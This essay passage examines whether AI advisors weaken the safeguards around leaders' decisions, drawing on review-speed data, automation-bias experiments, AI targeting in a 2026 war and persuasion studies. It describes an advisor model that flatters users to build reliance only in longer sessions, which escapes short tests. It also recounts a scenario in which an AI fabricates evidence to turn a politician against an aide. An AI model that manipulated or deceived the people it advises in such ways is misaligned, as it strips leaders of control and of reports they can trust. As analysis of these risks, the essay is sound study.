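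An ordinary property can also matter ethically, as speed did when it changed what a fair election required. A list of differences between chatbots and people therefore can't settle the question without an explanation of how each difference affects the leader taking the advice. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) similarly treats generative AI as a separate subject in ethics only if the feature that distinguishes the technology has clear ethical significance.

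### What psychologists compared

*Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review in Frontiers in Psychology, compared human and AI advisors directly. It covered 120 articles, screened from 755, and organised their findings under headings from older research on human advice. Much of what holds for human advisors also holds for AI; for example, people are more likely to consult either kind if they think it competent and trustworthy.

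Different things can make them think so. In a 2018 experiment that the review describes, participants preferred human advisors for identifying the emotion on a face in a photograph and AI advisors for doing a sum. The review cautioned that the preference for humans may not last, because some newer systems could already pick up subtle expressions. It also reported that people trust an AI advisor more when it looks human. That doesn't help a minister, because a company can make a good or a bad system look human.

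The review treats transparency and explainability as reasons to trust an AI advisor that do not apply to human advisors. This is hard to accept for people who advise leaders, since members of Weber's councils had to give reasons and a minister can ask her official to explain a forecast.

These findings show whom people consult and trust, but not whether they would notice bad advice. A minister could trust her official and her chatbot equally, yet be able to catch only the official's mistakes. The review also covers only systems that leave the decision to a person, and excludes those that act unless somebody overrides them. This distinction is based on formal authority, but a minister who signs every draft unread gives her advisory system much the same effective authority as one that acts unless she stops it.

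### Five safeguards and a test

A better comparison starts with what has limited human advisors. Much of that limitation has come from five safeguards, and each claimed difference between AI and human advisors could weaken one of them.

| Safeguard | How it limits a human advisor | Claimed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | An official takes days over a briefing, so colleagues can examine the last one | AI advice arrives faster than people can check it |
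| Limited persuasive power | An official with a weak case often fails to talk the minister round | AI argues more persuasively than people do |
| Readable motives | The minister can ask what the official stands to gain | Nobody can reliably tell why a model gave its answer |
| Rivals | A finance official has reason to expose a health official's exaggeration | AI advisors may share the same errors or fail to expose one another |
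| Limited reach | An official can work closely with only a few leaders | One system can advise thousands of leaders at once |

Relying on AI advisors differs in kind from relying on human advisors if an AI advisor defeats a safeguard, whether because of a threshold or a new property. A safeguard is defeated if no amount of it would let the leader regain control, just as no amount of vaccination would let the minister control the disease with an R₀ of 6. If more of the safeguard would be enough, as with the disease with an R₀ of 4, the advisor has only weakened it. The difference is also one of kind if AI advice creates a problem that needs a safeguard with no human precedent.

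Suppose a minister suspects that the chatbot used to prepare her hospital briefing has made a mistake. If someone in the finance ministry would spot it, her problem is that she has too few competing advisors, and she can consult more. But if everyone she could consult would ask the same chatbot and repeat its answer, more opinions would not help her find the mistake.

If it would take ten thousand analysts to check a chatbot's output, then under the test the chatbot has only weakened the safeguard, but no ministry will hire that many. It therefore matters how much more of a safeguard a leader would need, as well as whether any amount would be enough. A leader may also have reasons other than money to refuse a safeguard. Extra time to check a plan for an epidemic would give a minister back control, but if people are dying while she checks, she may reasonably decide not to take it.

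A verdict can also change if the safeguard gets better. With a vaccine that prevented 90 per cent of infections, the minister could stop the disease with an R₀ of 6 by vaccinating 93 per cent of people. Similarly, better tools might let analysts check advice that no number of them could check today. The claim that a safeguard is defeated applies only to the safeguard as it now works, and AI advisors will change too.

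### Whether the distinction is only verbal

A sceptic could object that all this only decides how to use the word "kind". The debate about computers gives the objection some support. In *Foundational issues in information ethics*, Himma (2007) identified four things that "unique" might mean in that debate. He almost immediately rejected the most extreme, that some acts involving computers fall outside ordinary moral concepts such as "permissible". A much milder one was that people lack the analogies that would help them see how existing principles apply. Maner and Johnson could also agree that computers had altered old problems, and Maner thought this alone would justify a separate field. Much of their remaining disagreement was about whether an altered problem counted as a new one.

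Whether a difference is one of kind matters more when the subject is a safeguard. If the health minister mistakes an R₀ of 6 for an R₀ of 4, she will keep ordering vaccine. Each case will infect 1.2 people instead of six, and the improvement may convince her that a few more doses would end the outbreak. Meanwhile, she will not have prepared anywhere to isolate the sick. If she makes the opposite mistake and concludes that the vaccine can't stop a disease with an R₀ of 4, she may abandon a policy that would have worked.

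If AI advisors only weaken the existing safeguards on advice, a government can respond in familiar ways, by hiring more analysts, consulting more rival advisors and allowing more time for decisions. But if AI advisors make a safeguard ineffective, spending more on it may reassure ministers without restoring their control. The government would then need a new safeguard, perhaps a limit on how many ministries may rely on the same model. Rulers seldom needed such a limit for human advisors, because one person could advise only so many ministries at a time.

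## Speed and frequency: advice that comes faster than it can be checked

Speed could weaken a leader's control in two ways. Advice may arrive faster than anyone can check it, so more mistakes get through. An AI advisor also answers immediately, so a leader can consult it far more often than she could consult an official. Each exchange may make her slightly more willing to accept the next answer, and this could happen even if she had enough time to check every one.

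### Twice the briefings, the same reviewers

Checking capacity is the amount of advice that the available people can examine properly in a given time. Suppose a health ministry produces 20 briefings a week and has four reviewers who each work 40 hours, which lets them spend eight hours on each briefing. One briefing in ten contains a serious mistake, and the reviewers find four out of five of these mistakes. On average, they catch 1.6 of the two mistakes each week, and 0.4 reach the minister.

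Then officials start drafting with a chatbot and produce 40 briefings a week, no better or worse than before. If the reviewers check 20 of them as thoroughly as ever and pass the rest unchecked, they still catch 1.6 mistakes. But the briefings now contain four mistakes, so 2.4 reach the minister, six times as many as before. The reviewers could instead spend four hours on every briefing. If they find the same fraction of the remaining mistakes each hour, they catch 55 per cent in four hours, and 1.8 reach the minister.

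Better drafts would help, but they would have to be much better to keep the minister from receiving more mistakes than before. Even if the reviewers spread their time evenly, the chatbot could make no more than one serious mistake in about 45 briefings. The chatbot has weakened the safeguard of having time to check, but the minister could instead restore it by hiring four more reviewers, which would return the share of faulty briefings to its earlier level.

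Extra staff help much less with a single urgent briefing. Eight people can check eight briefings in the time one person needs for one, but they can't check one briefing eight times as fast, because someone has to understand all of it. If the minister must decide before a competent person could do that, she would need a later deadline, because no number of reviewers would be enough.

### What happened at one software company

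*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company in a situation close to this example. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The study covers programmers rather than leaders, but nobody seems to have published equally detailed records from a ministry.

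By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI probably doesn't account for all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with others at the company in the same months, they estimated the gain from using AI at about 1.5 times.

More people were writing code too, so the company's total output grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as much work. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Checking capacity seems to have barely grown, and the extra work seems to have bypassed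 it.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones, a rough sign of bad code, fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that the company accepted as essentially flat, though it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. They treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out hidden costs, since neither measure would reveal a defect that nobody had noticed. The acceptance rate is an especially weak measure of quality, because the reviewers deciding what to accept had become more lenient.

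A ministry should be cautious about relying on those flat rates. Bad code often fails visibly, and a company can restore the old version. If a minister closes a hospital because of a faulty briefing, the fault may never be discovered, and reopening the hospital would be slow and expensive. The finding about reviewers seems more likely to apply to a ministry, because officials also have limited hours and can sign things without comment. The company measured success by accepted pull requests, which did not show that people were reviewing less of the code. A minister who counted briefings delivered on time would likewise miss a decline in checking.

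*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less clear version of this pattern in a larger collection of code, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with one. But the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on whose work gets reviewed than on how reviewers treat AI's work. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change, with or without AI, which suggests that they were paying less attention in general.

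### Automation bias among future officers

Extra time helps only people who use it to check the advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People show it when they act on a wrong recommendation or fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

Some of the closest evidence on leaders comes from people training to command. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) showed ten pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who had a few seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadets then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from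 nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

The cadets changed their answers much less often than the civilians did, and at almost the same rate whether the advice came from AI (6.5 per cent of cases) or a person (6.1 per cent). Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, perhaps because of their training, though they say they cannot prove the cause.

At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from almost anyone. On most of her files, the hospital minister is closer to the civilians than to the cadets.

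The cadets did respond to how the advisor was described. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when they read that it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. In the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, and the cadets could not find that out. Kahn and colleagues count the response as well-calibrated trust, but it would be so only if the description were reliable. A minister who reads a company's account of how thoroughly it tested its chatbot is in much the same position as the cadets.

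An advisor's good record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this sort with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. We would expect this from Aghion and Tirole's model, since a better advisor gives the minister less reason to check.

However, people under pressure do not always defer. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own judgement.

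### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the clearest recent case of AI shortening the time before military decisions. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Within Maven, Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. So AI was also writing some of the material that a lawyer or commander would use to decide whether a strike was permissible.

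American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Kahn and colleagues, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, say that US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a Washington research centre's estimate that the campaign settled after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day. A commander who personally approved 400 targets in a twelve-hour day would have 108 seconds for each. Commanders presumably shared this work. The Pentagon declined to discuss how Maven had performed.

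Maven also reduces the number of people involved. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about twenty people instead of more than two thousand. In an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's technology chief said that planning 1,000 targets in 2003 had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that in Iran one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that is literally true and the person worked 40-hour weeks, each target got 2.4 minutes. He was promoting his company's product, so his figures deserve some suspicion. But if a much smaller staff handles a list of targets, fewer people can notice a mistake in it.

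On the first day of the war, a cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. The building had once been inside the compound of a neighbouring naval base, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade or more. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Military Times reported on 24 March that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation.

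The strike is weak evidence that AI caused the mistake. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, because people maintained the data that went into Maven, and it was out of date. Armed forces have made similar mistakes without such systems. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers mistook its location for that of another building. The databases that should have exposed the error were also out of date.

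The school case is better evidence about checking. The school had a website and was active on social media, so a person with an hour might well have found it. Nobody has shown publicly whether the people responsible lacked the time or had it and didn't look. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. They also need enough time to check it.

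### How reliance could grow with use

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) modelled how a person could lose control to an advisor without anyone hurrying her. In his everyday example, an assistant gives driving directions that are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later she follows them turn by turn and could not find the way alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

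Let s be the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does what the advisor recommends with probability s, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. If s is 0.2, the hospital minister follows the chatbot on one file in five. Her share in the next round is

(1 − δ)s + η(1 − s)

where δ is the fraction of her reliance that fades and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. The message acts only on 1 − s, the part of her behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so growth slows as the share rises. If every message has the same strength, the share settles at η/(η + δ). When reliance never fades, it climbs all the way towards 1.

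Oberman measures a person's power by the best result she can guarantee whatever the advisor says. To show that this falls as the share rises, he has to assume that the advisor can recommend anything the person could have done unaided, including what she was about to do. He calls this assumption echo, and it is realistic for a chatbot, which can produce almost any text. Without it, influence could be a handicap to the advisor. For example, an official who wanted a hospital to stay open but could only ever say "close the hospital" would regret having an obedient minister.

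Suppose the minister's share rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The advisor could use two-fifths of its messages to recommend what it would have recommended before, and the rest to recommend what she already planned to do. She would then follow the old recommendations a fifth of the time and her own plan the rest of the time, exactly as when her share was 0.2. The advisor can therefore bring about everything it could when her share was smaller, and perhaps more. Its worst possible advice must be at least as bad for her, so the outcome she can guarantee is no better than before and often worse.

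In Oberman's simplest example, a person gets 1 for doing a hard, valuable task and 0 for an easy alternative, and she follows her advisor a share s of the time. If the advisor always recommends the easy task, she averages 1 − s. Her results don't suffer if it always recommends the valuable one. But if s is 0.5, she can still guarantee an average of only 0.5, because the advice could turn bad, as a chatbot's could overnight, and she would follow it half the time.

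The model leaves out people who think about the advice they get. A driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a route nobody recommended. Kristersson's habit of asking a chatbot for the opposite case is closer to this than to obedience, so the model describes deference better than reliance in general. In the model, a bad answer also can't directly reduce anyone's reliance, which can fall only by fading. That seems wrong, since most people trust an advisor less after catching it in a mistake.

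### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

An advisor may have a reason to build reliance even if it doesn't want power. Oberman supposes that it earns approval in each round, much as a chatbot does in training when people rate its answers. In his example, the most helpful answer earns 1. A message that builds reliance, perhaps through flattery, earns 0.1 less but closes 1 per cent of the gap between the person's current share and complete deference. In every later round, the advisor earns extra approval equal to the person's share, because someone who already defers will question the answers less. Approval counts for 5 per cent less with each round of delay, reliance doesn't fade during the session, and the person starts with a share of zero.

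A message that builds reliance in the first round raises the share to 0.01, which earns 0.01 in each later round. In a session of fifteen rounds there are fourteen later rounds, worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

and this is less than the 0.1 that the message cost. Any later attempt would have even less time to pay off, so the optimal advisor never builds reliance. With sixteen rounds the return is about 0.102, and now it does.

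In Oberman's example, the same advisor, with the same rewards, behaves well in short relationships and manipulates people in longer ones, so tests that use short sessions could miss the manipulation altogether. This pattern matters more than the exact numbers, which apply only to the example. Oberman works out the best policy for earning approval, but does not show that any existing chatbot has learned it.

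### Which limits help

The model is most useful for comparing safeguards. A single check before the minister starts using the chatbot achieves little. The check might correctly find that she ignores all the chatbot's advice, but her later conversations can change that. Measuring how far each message could shift her behaviour also achieves little, because no message can shift it by more than her current share, so every message passes. A message can even build reliance while recommending exactly what she was about to do.

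A cap on the share limits how much of her guarantee she can lose, if something outside the relationship enforces it. For example, the ministry could send her half of her files without AI advice. The advisor may still gain by building reliance up to the cap, and the cap does not undo decisions she has already made. Suppose she is repeatedly asked whether to close a hospital permanently, which she would never choose to do herself. Even with a 5 per cent cap, an advisor that recommends closure every time has a 95 per cent chance of getting it within 60 rounds.

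Keeping relationships short works differently, because the advisor in Oberman's example gains nothing by building reliance if the minister's share drops back to zero after every fifteen rounds. This doesn't limit how far her share can climb within a session, especially if she arrives already trusting the advisor, and it doesn't reopen hospitals that have closed. Oberman describes a reset as a memory wipe, but wiping a chatbot's memory of the minister would leave her habit of agreeing with it. Giving her a different advisor might come closer to a reset. Foreign ministries already move diplomats between countries, partly so that they don't grow too attached to their hosts.

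Oberman himself points out that the people who enforce a cap may be using AI advisors too, and their own reliance could grow. But he leaves out the loss of skill. If the minister forgets how to judge a briefing, the decisions she makes without advice get worse, and neither a cap nor a reset would reverse that.

### Twenty conversations a day

How often a leader consults an advisor could make a large difference in this model. The following illustration is not Oberman's, and its numbers are invented. Suppose 2 per cent of the minister's reliance fades each day, and each exchange closes 1 per cent of the gap between her current share and complete deference. With one exchange a day, growth and decay balance when

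0.01(1 − s) = 0.02s

and her share settles near 0.33. Twenty exchanges close about 18 per cent of the gap each day, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ is 0.182, and her share settles near 0.90. If she saw her advisor only once a week, it would settle near 0.07. Frequent use also gets her there sooner. Starting from zero, she covers half the distance to the final level in about three days at twenty exchanges a day, compared with 23 days at one.

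The mathematics also applies to human advisors. A private secretary who has twenty such exchanges a day with the minister ends up with a share of 0.90. Ambitious men wanted to be a Tudor king's groom of the stool, the attendant who helped him on the toilet, because the post gave them so much time alone with him. If frequent contact is the problem, reducing it is an old remedy that should work with chatbots too.

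But a minister may find this remedy harder to apply to a chatbot. Few officials could advise her twenty times a day, and the rest of the ministry would soon notice one who did. She can consult a chatbot that often, at any hour, without anybody knowing, and she may not keep count herself.

### Evidence from real conversations

There is little direct evidence that reliance on chatbots grows in this way. The largest relevant study is *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that ordinary consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, but did not study leaders. AI models read and classified the conversations to protect users' privacy.

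The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand Claude their moral judgements or actions that ought to express their own values. They called this disempowerment potential and graded it as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential was most common for false beliefs, at 0.076 per cent, or about one conversation in 1,300. The severe rates for moral judgements and actions were lower, but each was still above one in 10,000.

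Some conversations contained signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they seemed to have acted in a way that was not true to their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice.

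Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on society and culture, but under 1 per cent of those on software. A leader's questions often involve values, as personal questions do, so the rate may be higher than the low overall figure when a chatbot advises a leader.

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The researchers do not know why it rose. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people discussed cannot fully explain it. Different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings, so the rise doesn't show that individual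 users were becoming more reliant.

The study treated each conversation separately, so it could not test Oberman's model, which would require following one person's reliance from week to week. The evidence within conversations is mixed. False beliefs usually became more elaborate as the conversation went on. When people delegated actions, which is closer to what Oberman's share measures, they kept coming back for instructions but usually did not hand over increasingly consequential decisions.

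The ratings are more troubling for Oberman's model. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Oberman assumed that an advisor loses some approval now when it builds reliance, and that this loss is why his advisor behaves well in short sessions. If it loses no approval, it gains by building reliance in any relationship that lasts more than one round. But users rated different conversations, not two answers to the same question, so the ratings can't establish how much approval an advisor loses by building reliance. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of regretting what they had done.

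### Who sets the pace

A sceptic can reasonably answer much of this by saying that leaders set the pace. A minister can wait a month to act on a briefing that a chatbot wrote in a minute. The software company's technology chief chose to double output and could just as easily have set a target for human review. The United States chose the day it attacked Iran, and the school in Minab had been there for years. Even if other targets were urgent that day, it is hard to see why this one could not have waited for another check.

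Leaders can set the pace badly, though, and quick advice may tempt them to. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. American and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets within a month, yet almost nine months after the first attack the war had no decisive outcome. Feldstein observed that the targeting systems did not address whether more strikes would bring success. Leaders had to judge that themselves, and getting targets faster gave them no more time to think about it.

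AI can also speed up checking. An automated system could compare every set of coordinates with public listings of schools in seconds, and its accuracy would not drop as the work became repetitive. If an AI checker at the ministry found 60 per cent of the mistakes in the 40 weekly briefings before human reviewers spent four hours on each briefing, about 0.7 mistakes a week would reach the minister. This is more than the original 0.4, but she would be getting twice as many briefings, and the share with an undetected mistake would be slightly lower than before anyone used AI. The calculation assumes that the mistakes the checker misses are no harder than usual for people to spot, and that the checker is not prone to the same errors as the chatbot that wrote the drafts.

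Neither reply helps much when someone else sets the deadline. If an enemy's AI plans attacks in minutes, a commander who takes a day to check his own plan may lose the war before he finishes. He could let AI do the checking, but then he would be deferring to the checker, and adding officers would not give him the time to judge for himself. By the test for a difference in kind, time to check has failed as a safeguard, but the enemy's speed would have made it fail even if all his own advisors were human.

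Leaders have faced such deadlines before. Since around 1960, a missile launched from Russia has been able to reach the United States in about half an hour, which leaves a president only minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine. More advisors could not give the president more time, so the United States put part of its nuclear force in submarines that would survive an attack. A president who doubted the warning could wait and still retaliate.

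## Persuasive skill: being talked round and deferring to competence

A leader with plenty of time to check advice can still decide badly if her advisor talks her round. Suppose an official wants the hospital minister to close a hospital. He can argue for it with facts and reasons that she can judge for herself. He can flatter her by agreeing with whatever she seems to think, so that she enjoys his advice and trusts it more than she should. Or she may accept his recommendation without asking for reasons because he has been right so often.

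Imagining a small change helps to tell these routes apart. If the official's argument moved her, the same argument from a stranger should have moved her too. If flattery persuaded her, she would have thought less of him if he had disagreed with her. If she was relying on his record, she would have followed him just as readily if he had recommended keeping the hospital open.

### The politician and the aide

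Rushing's post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, includes a story about a busy politician whose AI tells him that a longtime aide is secretly undermining him. Evidence arrives over the following month. His chief of staff remarks that the aide has hardly been working and has left much of his job to his own AI. A think tank's graphs, which an AI made up, appear to show that the aide's foreign-policy advice has been consistently wrong. Constituents, some of whom don't exist, write in to demand action on the issue the aide told him to ignore. When the politician asks his AI for the case in the aide's favour, it gives him the worst arguments available.

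He has good reason to believe the AI. It once warned him about an infrastructure bill, and he ignored the warning. His state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, his approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping him recover.

Rushing thinks it is a mistake to picture an AI persuader as a salesman, because believing the AI will usually be in the politician's interest. The danger is that the politician won't notice one false claim among many surprising ones that turned out to be true. The sceptical commenter objected to calling this persuasion and described it as a temptation to defer to a competent advisor. Rushing had already partly agreed, writing that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive if it had earned enough trust and controlled enough of what people saw.

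The commenter's description fits most of the story. If the AI had vouched for the aide, the politician would presumably have believed that too. The invented graphs and emails are an exception because they could mislead him even if he distrusted the AI and judged the evidence himself. But learning to resist clever rhetoric would not protect him from either misplaced trust in the AI or fabricated evidence.

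His AI's record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose he has checked fifty of its surprising claims and all were true. An advisor whose claims were false 6 per cent of the time would still pass all fifty checks nearly one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045), so by the usual statistical standard he can rule out only error rates above about 6 per cent. This also assumes that the claim about the aide resembles the fifty he checked. An advisor that stood to gain from the aide's dismissal could tell the truth fifty times and then lie about the aide.

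Human advisors have exploited trust in the same way. Sejanus, who commanded the Roman emperor Tiberius's guard, shielded him with his body when the roof of a cave fell in during a dinner in AD 26. Tacitus wrote that Tiberius trusted Sejanus more afterwards, even when his advice was ruinous. Sejanus turned the emperor against members of his own family, and once Tiberius had retired to Capri, soldiers under Sejanus's command carried much of the emperor's mail. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia alerted him to Sejanus's plot against him in a letter she sent by a trusted slave.

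A gifted human advisor can use all three routes, but he has less capacity on each. He can recall only so many facts during a conversation, he can flatter only so many people before two of them compare what he told them, and he usually builds a record in one field. The politician's AI had been right about infrastructure, and he later believed it about an aide's loyalty. A civil engineer would have found it harder to gain that kind of trust outside his field, though Sejanus did something similar.

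### Debating champions against AI

The best evidence on persuasion by argument comes from four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and expert humans tried to persuade 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

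The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points on average, but AI moved people 4.6 points further. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and ordinary people by 8.2.

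Among participants who were initially opposed, 48 per cent ended up in favour after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of humans. Many of them may have been only mildly opposed. But a minister either closes a hospital or doesn't, so if she is almost undecided, a small change of opinion is enough to reverse her decision.

To help the humans catch up, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters made 54 per cent more factual claims afterwards, but their 1.0-point improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

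Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked much better. It normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly their length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, but about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated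 to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

This advantage is probably smaller in a ministry than in the experiments, where the debaters had to type everything during the conversation and could not paste in prepared text. An official can spend a week filling a briefing with facts, or he can talk to the minister. Six AI replies come to about 1,760 words, which he could say in about 12 minutes at an ordinary 150 words a minute, with notes because he might not be able to think of the facts that quickly.

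The effects also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Fading helps a minister whose decision can wait, but if she closed the hospital that afternoon, she might return to her old opinion by the summer, when the hospital was already gone.

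It is hard to know how far these results apply to leaders. The participants were members of the public in paid online studies, and none of them had staff to consult or would answer for the policy. Being well informed may not protect a minister much, because AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and still 5.4 among better informed ones. But every conversation was between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may not have the same advantage over people the audience already knows and trusts. A minister's closest advisors usually fit that description.

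### What persuasiveness costs in accuracy

In three earlier experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models, and counted 466,769 factual claims. They measured most of the effects against the opinions of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

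Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could (10.6 points against 8.3). Recasting arguments to suit the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalised propaganda.

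Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more. Two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. A company could therefore make the minister's chatbot noticeably more persuasive with a routine update.

The more persuasive release was also less accurate, by about 12.5 percentage points. When the researchers told it to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make about 22 claims per conversation and get 30 per cent of them wrong. The average in their experiments was about six claims, with 16 per cent wrong. A participant would therefore see six or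 seven false claims instead of about one.

Making false claims does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

Unlike the participants, a leader can ask her staff to check what the chatbot told her. But checking 22 claims takes longer than checking six, so a persuasive chatbot also takes up more of their time. If they check only half of the 22, they will probably miss about three false claims.

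### When half the advice is false

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions that have right answers, unlike questions of political opinion, so they could compare honest persuasion with deception. In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned more for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others exchanged messages with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned more if they succeeded.

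Quiz takers chose an answer 67.5 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9 per cent of the time when a human did. Claude's lead was 3.5 points when the answer was right and 10.3 points when it was wrong. People who worked alone got 70 per cent of the questions right, compared with 62 per cent when a human argued for the wrong answer and 55 per cent when Claude did.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 did less well, with no clear overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment. It beat them only at deception, by 34.7 per cent to 28.2 per cent. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

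Claude's lead also shrank with use. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each question after that, while the humans' persuasiveness stayed the same. The fall came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had remained confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

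People can lose trust in an AI that gives bad advice, which Oberman's model of growing reliance does not directly allow for. But they seem to have noticed the bad advice where they already knew the answer, and about half of what Claude argued for in the experiment was false. The politician's AI, by contrast, is almost always right, and he has no independent way to know what his aide is doing. Although experience protects people from an advisor that is often wrong, it can leave them more exposed to one that is wrong only once, about something important.

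### Asked to advise instead of persuade

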